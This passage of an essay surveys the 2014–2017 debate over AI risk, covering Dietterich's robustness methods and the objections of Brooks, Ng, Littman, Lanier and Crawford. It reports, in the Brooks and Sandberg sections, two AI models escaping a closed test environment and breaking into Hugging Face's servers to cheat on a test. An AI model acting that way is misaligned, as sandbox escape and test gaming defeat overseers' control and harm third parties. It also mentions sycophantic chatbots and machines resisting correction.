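Dietterich and Horvitz named another class of risk after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. In their example, a passenger tells a driverless car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles per hour. (The car in the January essay drove at 300 and ran over pedestrians.) They saw many stories about superintelligence as variations on this problem. Their remedy was a system that works out what people intend, considers whether most people would find its plan reasonable, and asks for guidance when it is unsure. This is close to Russell's proposal, though they started from an everyday car ride rather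 than a catastrophe. They did not discuss his claim that a capable machine has a reason to prevent people from correcting it.

Shared autonomy creates risk when control passes between people and machines. A pilot who suddenly takes over from an autopilot may not know what the aircraft is doing, and Dietterich and Horvitz cited China Airlines Flight 006 as an example. They thought AI could help by predicting when it would need a person and briefing that person in time.

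The last class of risks concerns jobs and the distribution of wealth. The AAAI presidents thought automation was already at least partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and median wages, and they left the remedies to economics and public policy.

The column also describes a scenario that doesn't fit neatly into any of the five classes. Somebody gives an autonomous system access to weapons, a large part of the financial markets or equipment that makes biological molecules, and doesn't supervise it carefully. Dietterich and Horvitz observed that such a system would not have to be particularly intelligent to be dangerous, as Wiener had argued in 1960.

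### Do the limits of computation rule out an intelligence explosion?

Their one technical objection to Good's intelligence explosion was that it conflicts with what researchers know about computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a program has to search every combination of n yes-or-no choices, which takes 2ⁿ steps. A machine that made itself a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more choices in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

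The argument is weaker than it looks. The known limits mostly concern the hardest cases, they apply to people as well, and we can't tell from them how far beyond human ability a machine could get before they mattered. Dietterich himself later supplied a good counterexample in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which reported that the size of the satisfiability problems that programs could solve in a fixed time grew a thousandfold between 1998 and 2010. A satisfiability problem asks for values that make a long logical formula true. Nobody knows a method that solves every such problem quickly, but researchers made large gains on practical cases by inventing better algorithms. In the Viewpoint, Dietterich and Horvitz admitted that nobody had studied the question formally and that machines designing themselves might still make significant jumps.

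Dietterich gave a more useful account of an intelligence explosion in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he broke it into four steps. A system would have to perform experiments, discover structure that makes hard problems easier, develop new computing methods, and grant its creations the autonomy and resources to do the same. He saw no danger of a chain reaction in the first three steps. He called the fourth, "reproduction with autonomy", dangerous. He knew of no system that had done it, but he could not rule out an explosion if the process ran for long enough.

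In a video interview, Communications of the ACM's *Rise of Concerns about AI*, he rejected the idea that enough AI "smartonium" would reach a threshold and set off a reaction by itself. The two statements are compatible. If the danger comes from granting autonomy, people can decide whether to grant it, whereas they might cross a threshold of intelligence without noticing.

### Why high stakes change the standard

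*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* is the published version of Dietterich's 2016 presidential address to AAAI. He accepted that the field had made progress. Google's speech recogniser, for example, had cut its word error rate from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015. An 8% error rate is tolerable in a phone assistant but would be unacceptable in the five uses that worried Dietterich: driverless cars, robotic surgery, automated trading, control of the power grid and autonomous weapons.

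Some of these uses also remove the usual protection against mistakes. A trading program can make thousands of trades too quickly for people to check each one. A flaw in one battlefield robot may exist in every robot of the same model, so they could all attack the wrong targets. Dietterich thought a treaty banning autonomous weapons would be safer.

Dietterich listed five things that such systems must withstand: mistakes by operators, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in their models of the world, and features of the world that the models leave out. He confined the address to the last two. Badly specified goals, Russell's central problem, therefore appear only briefly, as "a particularly serious form of human error", illustrated by the airport car. Dietterich's reason was that unknown unknowns would remain even if researchers solved everything else. That is true, but the same could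 be said of goals, since a machine that copes with every surprise may still be pursuing the wrong goal.

Nobody can avoid the problem by building a complete model. To predict whether a car will start, a system must consider the fuel, the battery and, in a famous example, whether there is a potato in the tailpipe. The list never ends, and neither does the list of an action's consequences. Dietterich added that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible, because in machine learning, roughly speaking,

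error rate ∝ model complexity / amount of training data.

A model ten times as complex needs about ten times as much data to be equally accurate, so designers with limited data have to leave things out of their models on purpose.

Dietterich then described eight ideas that researchers were already pursuing. He grouped them by whether they deal with known unknowns, the uncertainties that a system's model represents, or with unknown unknowns.

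| Known unknowns | Unknown unknowns |
|---|---|
| 1. Robust optimisation | 5. Detecting model failures |
| 2. Regularisation | 6. Causal models |
| 3. Risk-sensitive objectives | 7. Portfolios of methods |
| 4. Robust inference | 8. Expanding the model |

### Planning for errors in the model

Ordinary optimisation is fragile because the best solution often lies at the limit of what the model permits, where a small error does the most harm. Suppose a cargo plane can lift 1,200 kg and each box should weigh 10 kg. The optimal load is 120 boxes, and one slightly heavy box overloads the plane.

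Robust optimisation treats the errors as the moves of an opponent. The planner chooses x, the opponent chooses the errors δ, and the planner looks for

max over x of [ min over δ of J(x, δ) ], where the errors add up to at most B.

J is the value of the plan, and B is the opponent's budget. If every box may be 2 kg too heavy and the opponent has no budget limit, the planner must make the very cautious assumption that they all are, and can load only 100 boxes. If the planner assumes a total excess of at most 100 kg, the load rises to 110 boxes, because 110 × 10 + 100 = 1,200. By trying different values of B, the planner can see how many boxes must be left out for safety, in this case one for every 10 kg of allowance.

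Regularisation is the standard way to stop a learning system from memorising its training examples. Instead of minimising only the loss on the examples, the system minimises

total loss + λ × (complexity of the model).

A larger λ forces the learning algorithm to find a simpler model. Dietterich cited a 2009 proof that, for one kind of classifier, the linear support vector machine, penalising complexity in this way is equivalent to training against an opponent who can move the examples by a total distance of λ. Machine learning had therefore been using a mild form of robust optimisation for years. The adversarial training that researchers later used against altered pictures is a much more demanding form.

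Risk-sensitive objectives change what a system maximises. The usual objective is the average reward, but a plan for managing an endangered species might have a good average even though the species dies out a quarter of the time. Dietterich favoured conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

Suppose policy A pays 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, while policy B always pays 4. The mean for A is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so a system that maximises the mean chooses A. The worst 5% of A's outcomes are all −100, so a system that maximises CVaR at 5% chooses B. If CVaR is the mean of a larger fraction α of the worst outcomes, its value for A is 10 − 5.5/α.

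| Share of worst outcomes counted (α) | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −100 | 4 |
| 10% | −45 | 4 |
| 50% | −1 | 4 |
| 100% (the ordinary mean) | 4.5 | 4 |

There is a reason beyond caution to prefer B, because A loses its advantage if the disaster is even slightly more likely than the model assumes. If the probability is above about 5.5%, B also has the higher mean, and a designer would need thousands of trials to distinguish 5% from 5.5% reliably.

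Dietterich described a proof by Yinlam Chow and colleagues that makes the connection exact. In it, an opponent can multiply the probabilities in the system's model, as long as they still add up to 1 and the product of the multipliers along any sequence of events is at most η. The policy that maximises CVaR at α = 1/η does best against this opponent. With η = 2, the opponent can double the chance of A's disaster to 10%. A is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the figure in the table for α = 50%.

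In Dietterich's illustration, switching to a CVaR policy raised the average of the worst tenth of outcomes from 3.06 to 3.94, but gave up a significant amount of reward in the good cases. This trade-off can be absurd. If policy C yields 1,000 with probability 0.95 and 3.9 otherwise, CVaR at 5% still favours policy B, because B averages 4 in its worst 5% of outcomes. Somebody has to choose α, the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

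Robust inference applies the same caution to a system's beliefs. One method gives each uncertain quantity a range of probabilities instead of a single one. For example, if the chance of A's disaster is between 3% and 8%, A's mean is between 1.2 and 6.7. A related method for diagnosis picks the test most likely to produce a conclusion that further tests would not overturn.

### Noticing what the model leaves out

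None of these methods helps with an outcome the model doesn't contain. The opponent in Chow's method can multiply a probability by any factor within the budget, but an outcome with a probability of zero stays at zero. So the other four ideas have to work differently, and they have far fewer proofs behind them.

Detecting model failures means noticing that a model has gone wrong before acting on its output. Dietterich's group had trained a program to identify insects from freshwater streams, whose populations indicate the health of the water. It did well on the 54 groups it was trained on, but real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the program assigned each of these to one of the 54. When the group made it abstain when its confidence was low, it still accepted 20% of the new objects and rejected 20% of the familiar ones.

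The group then tried the remedy it was studying with its FLI grant, an anomaly detector that rejects unusual inputs before they reach the classifier. Dietterich, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a talk, gave a formula for the anomaly score in a system that acts over time. The system predicts what it will observe next and then calculates

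anomaly score = −log P(next observation | current observation, action).

More surprising observations get higher scores. If a driverless car assigns a probability of 0.99 to a clear road and 0.01 to an obstacle, seeing a clear road scores 0.01 and seeing an obstacle scores 4.6 (using natural logarithms).

In a test on printed letters, the group trained a system on only A and B and then showed it the whole alphabet. The detector did better than an established method based on the classifier's confidence, but to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. If 1% of the inputs in some application were new, such a detector would correctly flag about 95 out of every 10,000 inputs and wrongly flag about 4,950, so operators would soon stop checking the flagged inputs.

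The insect project also showed that designing a system only for accuracy on known categories can discard information needed to detect new ones. The group had started with black-and-white pictures because they were enough to tell the known insects apart. Dietterich (2017), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, noted that colour turned out to be very useful for recognising new kinds.

A system can detect a change in its inputs more easily if it can wait. It can compare its latest k inputs with the k before them and raise an alarm if the two sets look different, but it then reacts up to k inputs late. That delay might be less of a problem for a trading program than for a car.

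The case for causal models is that they remain accurate in more situations than correlations do. A barometer's needle falls when a storm is coming. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, a system that has learned only this correlation might predict a storm, but one that models air pressure as the cause of the needle's movement would not.

Portfolios combine several methods in case one fails. SATzilla, a program for satisfiability problems, briefly tries two solvers and then uses features of the problem to choose among seven. On a set of 1,490 problems with a limit of 1,200 seconds each, it solved 92%, compared with 80% for the best single solver. Dietterich recognised that this success doesn't carry over easily to other tasks. A group of image classifiers can't check its answer the way a solver can check whether it has found a solution.

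He also wanted systems to understand the same thing in several ways. One program correctly captioned a photograph "a black and white cat is sitting on a chair", but it could not infer that the chair's owner might want to sit there, so it could not predict that the cat would soon have to move.

The last idea, expanding the model, is to give systems more knowledge. Dietterich thought existing systems failed mainly because they had "a model of almost nothing". But every addition may introduce an error, which then spreads through the system's reasoning. Search companies can find such errors because people make millions of queries a day, and a wrong answer rarely hurts anyone. The makers of a surgical robot can't learn from mistakes as safely, because a mistake could injure a patient.

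### What had worked by 2024

Eight years after the address, Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, reported on progress to an international AI conference. Detecting new categories had proved especially difficult for deep networks. The obvious method is to measure how far a new picture lies from familiar ones in the features a network has learned. On a set of small photographs with 80 known and 20 new categories, two methods of this kind scored 0.51 and 0.44. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random picture from a new category as stranger than a random one from a known category, so guessing would score 0.5.

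A simpler method did better. Before a network picks a category, it calculates a raw score, called a logit, for each one. The method uses the highest logit. If that is low, the picture probably belongs to none of the categories. This method scored 0.72 on the same photographs and between 0.73 and 0.91 in other tests.

Dietterich and his colleague Alex Guyer explained the result with what they called the familiarity hypothesis. It holds that a network that has never learned about elephants doesn't detect an elephant's trunk and tusks, only the absence of features it knows, such as those for a dog's head. To test this, they blurred the object in each picture and recorded which features responded less. Of these, the features that counted in favour of a category contributed most of the highest logit, as the hypothesis predicts.

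The method therefore misses new features on familiar objects. A network trained to recognize elephants will classify an elephant with wings as an elephant. The method will also raise a false alarm when something hides part of a familiar object. Dietterich concluded that reliable detection needs a measure of distance or a full model of what inputs look like, although both approaches had worked badly.

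The most encouraging results came from improving systems in general. Sagar Vaze and colleagues had found that training an ordinary classifier carefully also made it better at spotting new categories. Dietterich credited foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, with "revolutionary improvements" in the features that networks learn. A car's vision system might never have seen a Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel, but a broadly trained network should at least have features that distinguish it from everything else. Expanding the model has arguably advanced the most of his eight ideas, mostly because companies wanted more capable systems.

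This partly supports people who expected reliability to come with capability. But Dietterich warned that what foundation models learn may be unreliable. He still wanted guarantees that do not depend on where the data came from, such as a proof that a network's output never changes too abruptly between similar inputs.

### Reliable organisations

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) extended the argument from machines to the people who run them. He observed that human organisations deploy every AI system, and argued that if the use is dangerous, the people and the AI together have to work as a high-reliability organisation.

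The term "high-reliability organisation" comes from Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, who studied how the crews of aircraft carriers and the operators of nuclear plants and power grids avoid accidents. Such organisations assume that their systems have undiscovered faults, and treat every near miss as a sign of one. They distrust simple explanations, constantly track what is happening, and practise recovering from errors. In a crisis, authority passes to whoever can solve the problem, regardless of rank.

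In his slides on these organisations, Dietterich graded AI on the work they do.

| Task | AI alone | AI with a human team |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the situation | A | C |
| Detect anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explain them | D | D |
| Improvise a solution | F | D |

In these grades, which are one expert's judgement, adding people helps with improvisation but hurts awareness, because people and machines misunderstand each other. One of Dietterich's examples is a new Patriot missile crew with a broken radio link. Their system mistook a returning British jet for a missile, the crew trusted it, and two people died.

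Machines have difficulty recognising near misses because they have to consider what could have happened. Suppose a car's rule is to stay two metres from pedestrians, and someone jumps out of its way. Dietterich pointed out that the car will record that it kept its distance and detect no problem. To recognise the near miss, it has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

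Dietterich's slides end with the rule that nobody should deploy AI without ensuring that the human organisation is highly reliable. This is a demanding standard, and the evidence for it is limited because LaPorte and his colleagues chose organisations with good records, which makes it hard to know how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. The rule also suits AI used by a power company better than a chatbot, whose users mostly don't belong to any organisation that supervises it.

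Engineers have since applied the same principles within AI systems themselves. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) draws on them to manage AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) matches each of the five principles to part of a design in which several language models do the same task and compare their answers. The fit is loose, because the design treats a consensus among the models as deferring to expertise, whereas on an aircraft carrier that means finding the one person who knows what to do.

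Consensus works well when errors are independent. If five runs each have a 5% chance of error, a majority will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But if the input is unlike anything the model has encountered, all five may make the same mistake, and voting won't correct it. *The Six Sigma Agent* also warns that high reliability may lead people to rely on such systems too much, and says that human oversight remains essential.

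## 2014 to 2017: the case that the concern was premature

Dietterich and Horvitz doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines, but they still wanted much of Russell's research. Other researchers called the worry premature, which could mean at least four things. Rodney Brooks thought dangerous machines were centuries away. Andrew Ng saw no way to do useful work on them yet. Michael Littman thought a runaway rise in machine intelligence was close to impossible, and Jaron Lanier thought that talk of intelligent machines was already hurting people. A person can accept any one of these claims without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

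### Are dangerous machines centuries away?

Brooks, a roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He accepted that deep learning had made progress, but only on one part of intelligence. A network could pick out cats in videos without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions, an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them, and hands or tools better than theirs.

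Brooks thought the Roomba perhaps had more volition than any other robot in use. It starts on schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture, avoids stairs and circles wherever its sensors detect dirt. But it can't tell a person from a chair, and it has no concept of a house. Brooks doubted that faster chips would close the gap. He drew an analogy with aviation, where people had flown winged aircraft for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as a bird does. Most of the progress toward that landing came from understanding the mathematics of stalling.

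Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and forecasters in every decade tended to put it 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that they were all guessing. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts of several hundred years as much as forecasts of 20. Brooks himself called the time scale "a completely open question" in the same essay.

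Brooks's emphasis on malevolence also misses Russell's argument that a machine can be dangerous simply because it has the wrong objective. A Roomba that can't tell a person from a chair is harmless because it is small and weak, but a stronger machine with the same ignorance would be more dangerous. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* made this reply to other sceptics that autumn. It added that MIRI wanted work to start early because the problem might take several decades to solve. MIRI's researchers didn't expect human-level AI within a decade or two, and several of them expected it later than the most cited AI scientists did. Brooks could therefore have been right about the next 30 years without refuting their argument.

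Yann LeCun's position was milder than his reputation suggests. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post from May 2015, quotes him calling the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Asked to clarify, he said that people should think about even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising and design precautions, as bioethics panels had done before genetic engineering became common, but that there was quite a bit of time. Apart from the remark about time, his answer roughly matches the open letter's recommendations.

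Brooks's forecast has a mixed record after twelve years. He allowed that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard by about 2044. Chatbots can already explain why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, although people disagree about whether that counts as knowing. In July 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The models did this to cheat on the test, without instructions to break in, physical bodies or malice.

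Brooks's forecasts about the physical world have held up better. The latest report in Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, the series that Horvitz founded in 2014, still lists AI with a body among the field's grand challenges, as Robohub noted in November 2026. Brooks has kept to his position. In 2018 he began publishing dated predictions and grading them every January, and he predicted that a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048. In a 2025 essay he argued that humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands by watching videos, because videos leave out touch. He is also fond of Amara's law, which he discussed in Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Sceptics usually quote the first half, but the second half implies that forecasts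 like his own from 2014 may underestimate AI's long-run effect.

LeCun still dismisses the danger, and in 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He left Meta (formerly Facebook) at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds systems which learn how the physical world works, because he thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence. His argument is now more about how to reach that level than about how far away it is, and he presumably doesn't expect it to take centuries, since he founded a company to build what he thinks is missing.

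### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng, a member of the 2009 panel, had worked on AI at Stanford and Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and overcrowding and pollution might then kill some of them. He thought this would matter a great deal, but that nobody could do anything about it yet.

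Ng's comparison is usually quoted as a forecast, and he did say that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He ended with a more careful point, "I don't know how to productively work on that," which someone could believe even if dangerous machines were only 30 years away. In the break-even condition from the insurance argument, this point means that early research would prevent almost none of the harm, however large the harm.

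Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, gave the best reason for thinking the concern was premature. Kaufman reports in *Conversation with Michael Littman* that Littman worried people working on the long-term risk were making deductions that agreed with one another but hadn't been tested against the world. If researchers can't tell whether they are making progress, Littman said, they probably aren't. An engineer can find out within a day whether a new spam filter is better, but someone who proves a theorem about a future machine may never learn whether the theorem applies.

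This is a serious objection, and much of the early theory is open to it. But Ng's comparison assumes that there would be early warning of the problem. Suppose a Martian colony starts with 1,000 people and grows by 2% a year. It takes about 350 years to reach a million, and the colonists will notice the crowding long before then. They can also respond gradually, by building more homes or having fewer children. The two sides disagreed about whether AI would give a similar warning. Russell later compared AI development instead to a project to move the whole human race to Mars with no plan for what people would breathe when they got there.

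The usefulness of early work also depends on how closely future systems resemble present ones. Jeff Kaufman asked Littman whether people might reach human-level AI just by improving deep networks and learning from rewards, without any new understanding of intelligence. Littman thought this was impossible. He had found deep learning more brittle than he expected, since published results often depended on getting many settings just right. He thought that getting better at specifying what people care about was a great research problem, and he was working on it himself, but he didn't expect the results to apply to human-level AI because nobody knew what it would look like.

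The evidence has since moved against Littman on that point but hasn't settled it. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the 2026 Stanford panel credited the main advances of the previous five years to scaling, meaning more data and computing power. The leading systems are still neural networks, and people still train them partly by reward, so work done in 2015 on the goals such systems learn was more relevant than Littman supposed. But the panel also found that scaling was running into limits on data and computing power, so human-level AI may still need new ideas.

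Oren Etzioni, who had written the paper on softbots with Weld and now ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, proposed a compromise in 2020. He suggested watching for "canaries", achievements that would show human-level AI was getting closer, such as AI doctors or cars that drive themselves as well as people do. He thought there was no need for alarm until then. His proposal is better than a bare date because it tells people what would change his mind, but it only works if the canary appears early enough for the research to be finished before the danger arrives. If the canary appears 10 years before the danger and the research takes 20, the research will finish too late. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and nobody can say how much time that leaves.

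Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, makes a similar objection to waiting for an accident. In an essay described in Omni's *AI-forskaren*, he cites the Hugging Face break-in as one of several warnings that have already occurred. He argues that by the time an incident is too big to ignore, it will probably be too late to step in. This isn't true of every kind of accident. People learned to make aircraft safe largely by studying crashes, which they could do because a crash destroys one aircraft and doesn't harm the people who investigate it. Sandberg's argument holds only if the first really large AI accident will be hard to recover from.

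Ng has tried to test the danger directly. In 2023 he wrote in his newsletter that he had given GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, access to a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, then asked it to reduce carbon emissions and reminded it that people cause them. He tried many wordings, but it never used the command. This is reasonable evidence that one company had trained its model to refuse an obviously terrible act. It is much weaker evidence about what a model will do when the harmful step is less obvious and nobody is trying to provoke it, which is closer to what happened at Hugging Face.

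Ng considered lost jobs a bigger worry than evil machines, and he repeated both views at a conference the following year (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). AI has since begun to affect jobs, but the size of the effect is disputed. According to a Stanford estimate cited by Infobae, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other occupations. However, a study by the AI company Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in those jobs but no extra unemployment, and researchers in Denmark found no effect on earnings or hours.

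### Could intelligence run away?

Littman had a separate argument against Good's intelligence explosion. In *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)*, published on 28 January 2015, soon after the open letter appeared, he divided the story in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* into three parts: computers and software improve, a machine of human ability then improves itself extremely fast, and finally a superintelligence outmanoeuvres humanity. Littman agreed that computers and software were improving, but he objected to the explosion, which he said "demonstrably violates what we know of computer science and natural intelligence".

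Littman gave both physical and mathematical reasons. Faster computers have to be built from real materials, the cost of making chips rises exponentially, and quantum physics limits how quickly a transistor can switch. Most of the computational problems associated with intelligence are also NP-complete, meaning that they are among the hardest problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast method that solves every case of such a problem. Littman wrote that people get by because they "cheat", reasoning about a cartoonish model of whatever interests them and giving up accuracy for speed. A faster computer would face the same trade-off, since it couldn't accurately simulate reality faster than reality itself.

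Littman was wrong to use factoring a large number as his example, because nobody has shown that it is NP-complete and most specialists believe it is not. Many planning and scheduling problems are at least as hard as NP-complete problems and would have been better examples. His remark about cheating weakens his case more than this error does. If people succeed with rough models, a machine can outdo them with better rough models and doesn't need perfect solutions. A weather computer forecasts tomorrow's weather in a few hours by ignoring almost everything about the atmosphere, and its forecast is still better than one anyone could make by looking at the sky.

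Littman had once illustrated the point with a joke. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, an interview from his years at Rutgers University, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112. He said he had taken 2050 from a graph about 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. Trying every possibility for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, but researchers keep finding methods that take cⁿ steps for ever smaller values of c. He had drawn a line through those values, and it fell below 1 in 2050, which would mean someone had found a fast method for every NP-complete problem.

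He didn't take the forecast seriously, and nobody should, but the values of c really have fallen, and that matters a great deal. With 100 variables, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ steps, more than any computer could finish. If c is 1.3, 1.3¹⁰⁰ is about 250 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. The problem remains exponentially hard, but a better method has made a case of this size practical, as happened with the satisfiability programs that Dietterich described.

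Littman's other argument is stronger. He told the same interviewer that intelligence isn't something that introspection can turbocharge, because it involves trying things in the world and seeing what works. Suppose a share s of the time spent on research goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, and a machine does the rest k times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

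If a machine thinks a thousand times faster than people, research goes only about five times faster when experiments take 20% of the time, and about 91 times faster when they take 1%. So the argument is strong for medicine, where a trial may take years whoever designs it. It is weaker for AI research, where many experiments are computer programs that a better method or more chips can speed up.

Littman put the chance of a human-level machine making itself massively superhuman within five years at "essentially zero". He raised this to 1% if the machine also had a fast internet connection, because five years would leave time for some experiments. Evidence since then is mixed and does not yet show how quickly AI will improve itself. Sandberg's essay cites a report that AI is already speeding up the development of more powerful AI, which is the loop Good described. The Stanford panel reported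 constraints on data and computing power, the kind of physical bottleneck Littman expected.

Ruling out an intelligence explosion would not answer Russell's argument, because none of his premises mentions one. The AAAI presidents had also pointed out that a poorly supervised system could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent. A reader of Littman's interview similarly replied that a machine good only at physics and engineering might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Littman did not object to research on more ordinary failures. In his op-ed he said that concerns such as trading programs crashing the economy and power grids overreacting to fluctuations should play a central role in how people develop AI, and he welcomed discussion of how to make it "robust and beneficial".

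He later chaired the second Stanford panel, which reported in 2021. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* summarised the report as saying that the field had reached a turning point and had to pay attention to the everyday uses of AI and the ways people were abusing it. The order of priorities was much the same as in his op-ed, but the tone was a good deal more urgent.

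### The cost of talking about it

The remaining objection is that discussing the danger does harm whether or not the danger is real. In his November 2014 Edge talk, Lanier distinguished AI's techniques, which he admired and had helped develop, from the "mythology" that researchers are creating a new kind of being. He blamed the mythology for several kinds of damage.

One risk is an "AI winter", in which researchers promise too much, disappoint their backers and lose their funding. LeCun feared this too, and wrote in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. No such winter has followed the warnings of 2014. The 2026 Stanford panel reported that investment in AI infrastructure is now so large that it supports parts of the American economy. It also reported fears of a financial bubble, and Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, highlighted its remark that AI "is not yet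 paying its way". A crash is therefore quite possible. But investors put in the money because companies promised capable and profitable systems, so if they lose it, the people who warned of disaster will bear rather little of the blame.

Lanier's economic argument has lasted better. He said that translation software, which seemed to work by itself, depended on examples taken every day from millions of human translators, who received nothing for them and were losing their livelihoods. Describing the software as an intelligent being made it easier to overlook them. Lanier compared this to telling workers they are building a pyramid for a god when the benefit goes to an elite. The same complaint now applies to the use of writers' and artists' work to train language and image models. In *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, he still argued that people should treat AI as a tool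 rather than a creature, and that those who supply the data should get credit and payment.

Lanier also saw a problem in systems that learn what people like. Suppose a film service shows nine thrillers for every documentary. A viewer with no preference who picks at random will watch thrillers 90% of the time. A system that learns from her choices will infer that she loves thrillers and offer her even more. Lanier said that such a system can't distinguish measurement from manipulation without observing people its recommendations haven't influenced. This bears directly on Russell's remedy, which was for machines to learn human values from human behaviour. If the machines already shape that behaviour, they may learn preferences that they created. The Stanford panel cited an experiment, published in *Science* in 2026, in which people who talked to a chatbot designed to agree with them became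 surer that they were right and less willing to resolve conflicts. They also preferred its answers.

Lanier was less convincing on danger itself. He imagined cheap drones that hunt and kill people, and argued that it didn't matter whether terrorists or an AI system controlled them. The harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, he thought, and society would have to keep such drones from spreading either way. This is sensible for drones, but MIRI replied that focusing on the actuator was like saying people rule the planet because of their hands. It also gave the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated trading program had no dangerous actuator, only permission to trade, and nearly bankrupted the firm faster than anyone could react.

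Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, called the worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" in a June 2016 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She observed that the people who worried most were mostly affluent white men, for whom a superintelligent predator might well be the biggest threat. She argued that other people were already suffering injustices from AI. Her examples included photo software that labelled black people as gorillas and a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit another crime.

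Reporters at ProPublica had tested that program in one Florida county and found it about equally accurate for black and white defendants, but it made different kinds of mistakes for each group. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that sold it replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both statements were roughly true. Mathematicians soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be fair in both senses.

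So Crawford's example is also a case of an objective that leaves out something people care about, and of an average that hides who bears the mistakes. It supports research on robustness, as long as researchers ask for whom the system fails. Her charge of distraction is harder to assess, because she gave no evidence that money or attention given to superintelligence would otherwise have gone to the problem of discrimination. Musk was very unlikely to spend his 10 million dollars on auditing court software. But attention from journalists and politicians is scarcer, and she may well have been right that superintelligence drew it away from discrimination.

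The first Stanford panel reached a similar view that September. Its 17 members, chaired by Peter Stone, described how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, including its transport, health care and policing. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and said that nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own or was likely to do so soon. They feared that misunderstanding would turn the public against useful technology and lead to bad regulation. They also wanted more research on making AI fair, secure and trustworthy.

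The series' 2026 panel no longer treated the two concerns as rivals. It concluded that AI risks once seen as "pure science fiction" were now emerging, and said in the same sentence that existing ethical concerns needed ever more attention. Some critics still think the balance is wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded, complains in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* that people often discuss extinction without measurable evidence. She would rather have rigorous tests of concrete dangers, such as AI in the operation of nuclear systems. Her complaint is considerably narrower than Crawford's, since a nuclear accident is not an everyday injustice.

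### What did the experts think?

Both sides claimed the support of the field. In 2015, journalists quoted Ng and LeCun as evidence that real AI researchers weren't worried. A post on the blog Slate Star Codex answered with a list of prominent researchers who were, including McAllester, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Such a list can show that concerned experts exist, but not how common they are. The post concluded that the two camps differed less than their quotations suggested. Both thought that a few bright people should work on the problem and that nobody should panic, but sceptics stressed the second point and the worried stressed the first.

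In March 2016, AAAI sent its 193 Fellows a one-question anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf, and 80 replied. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when the Fellows thought it would arrive.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
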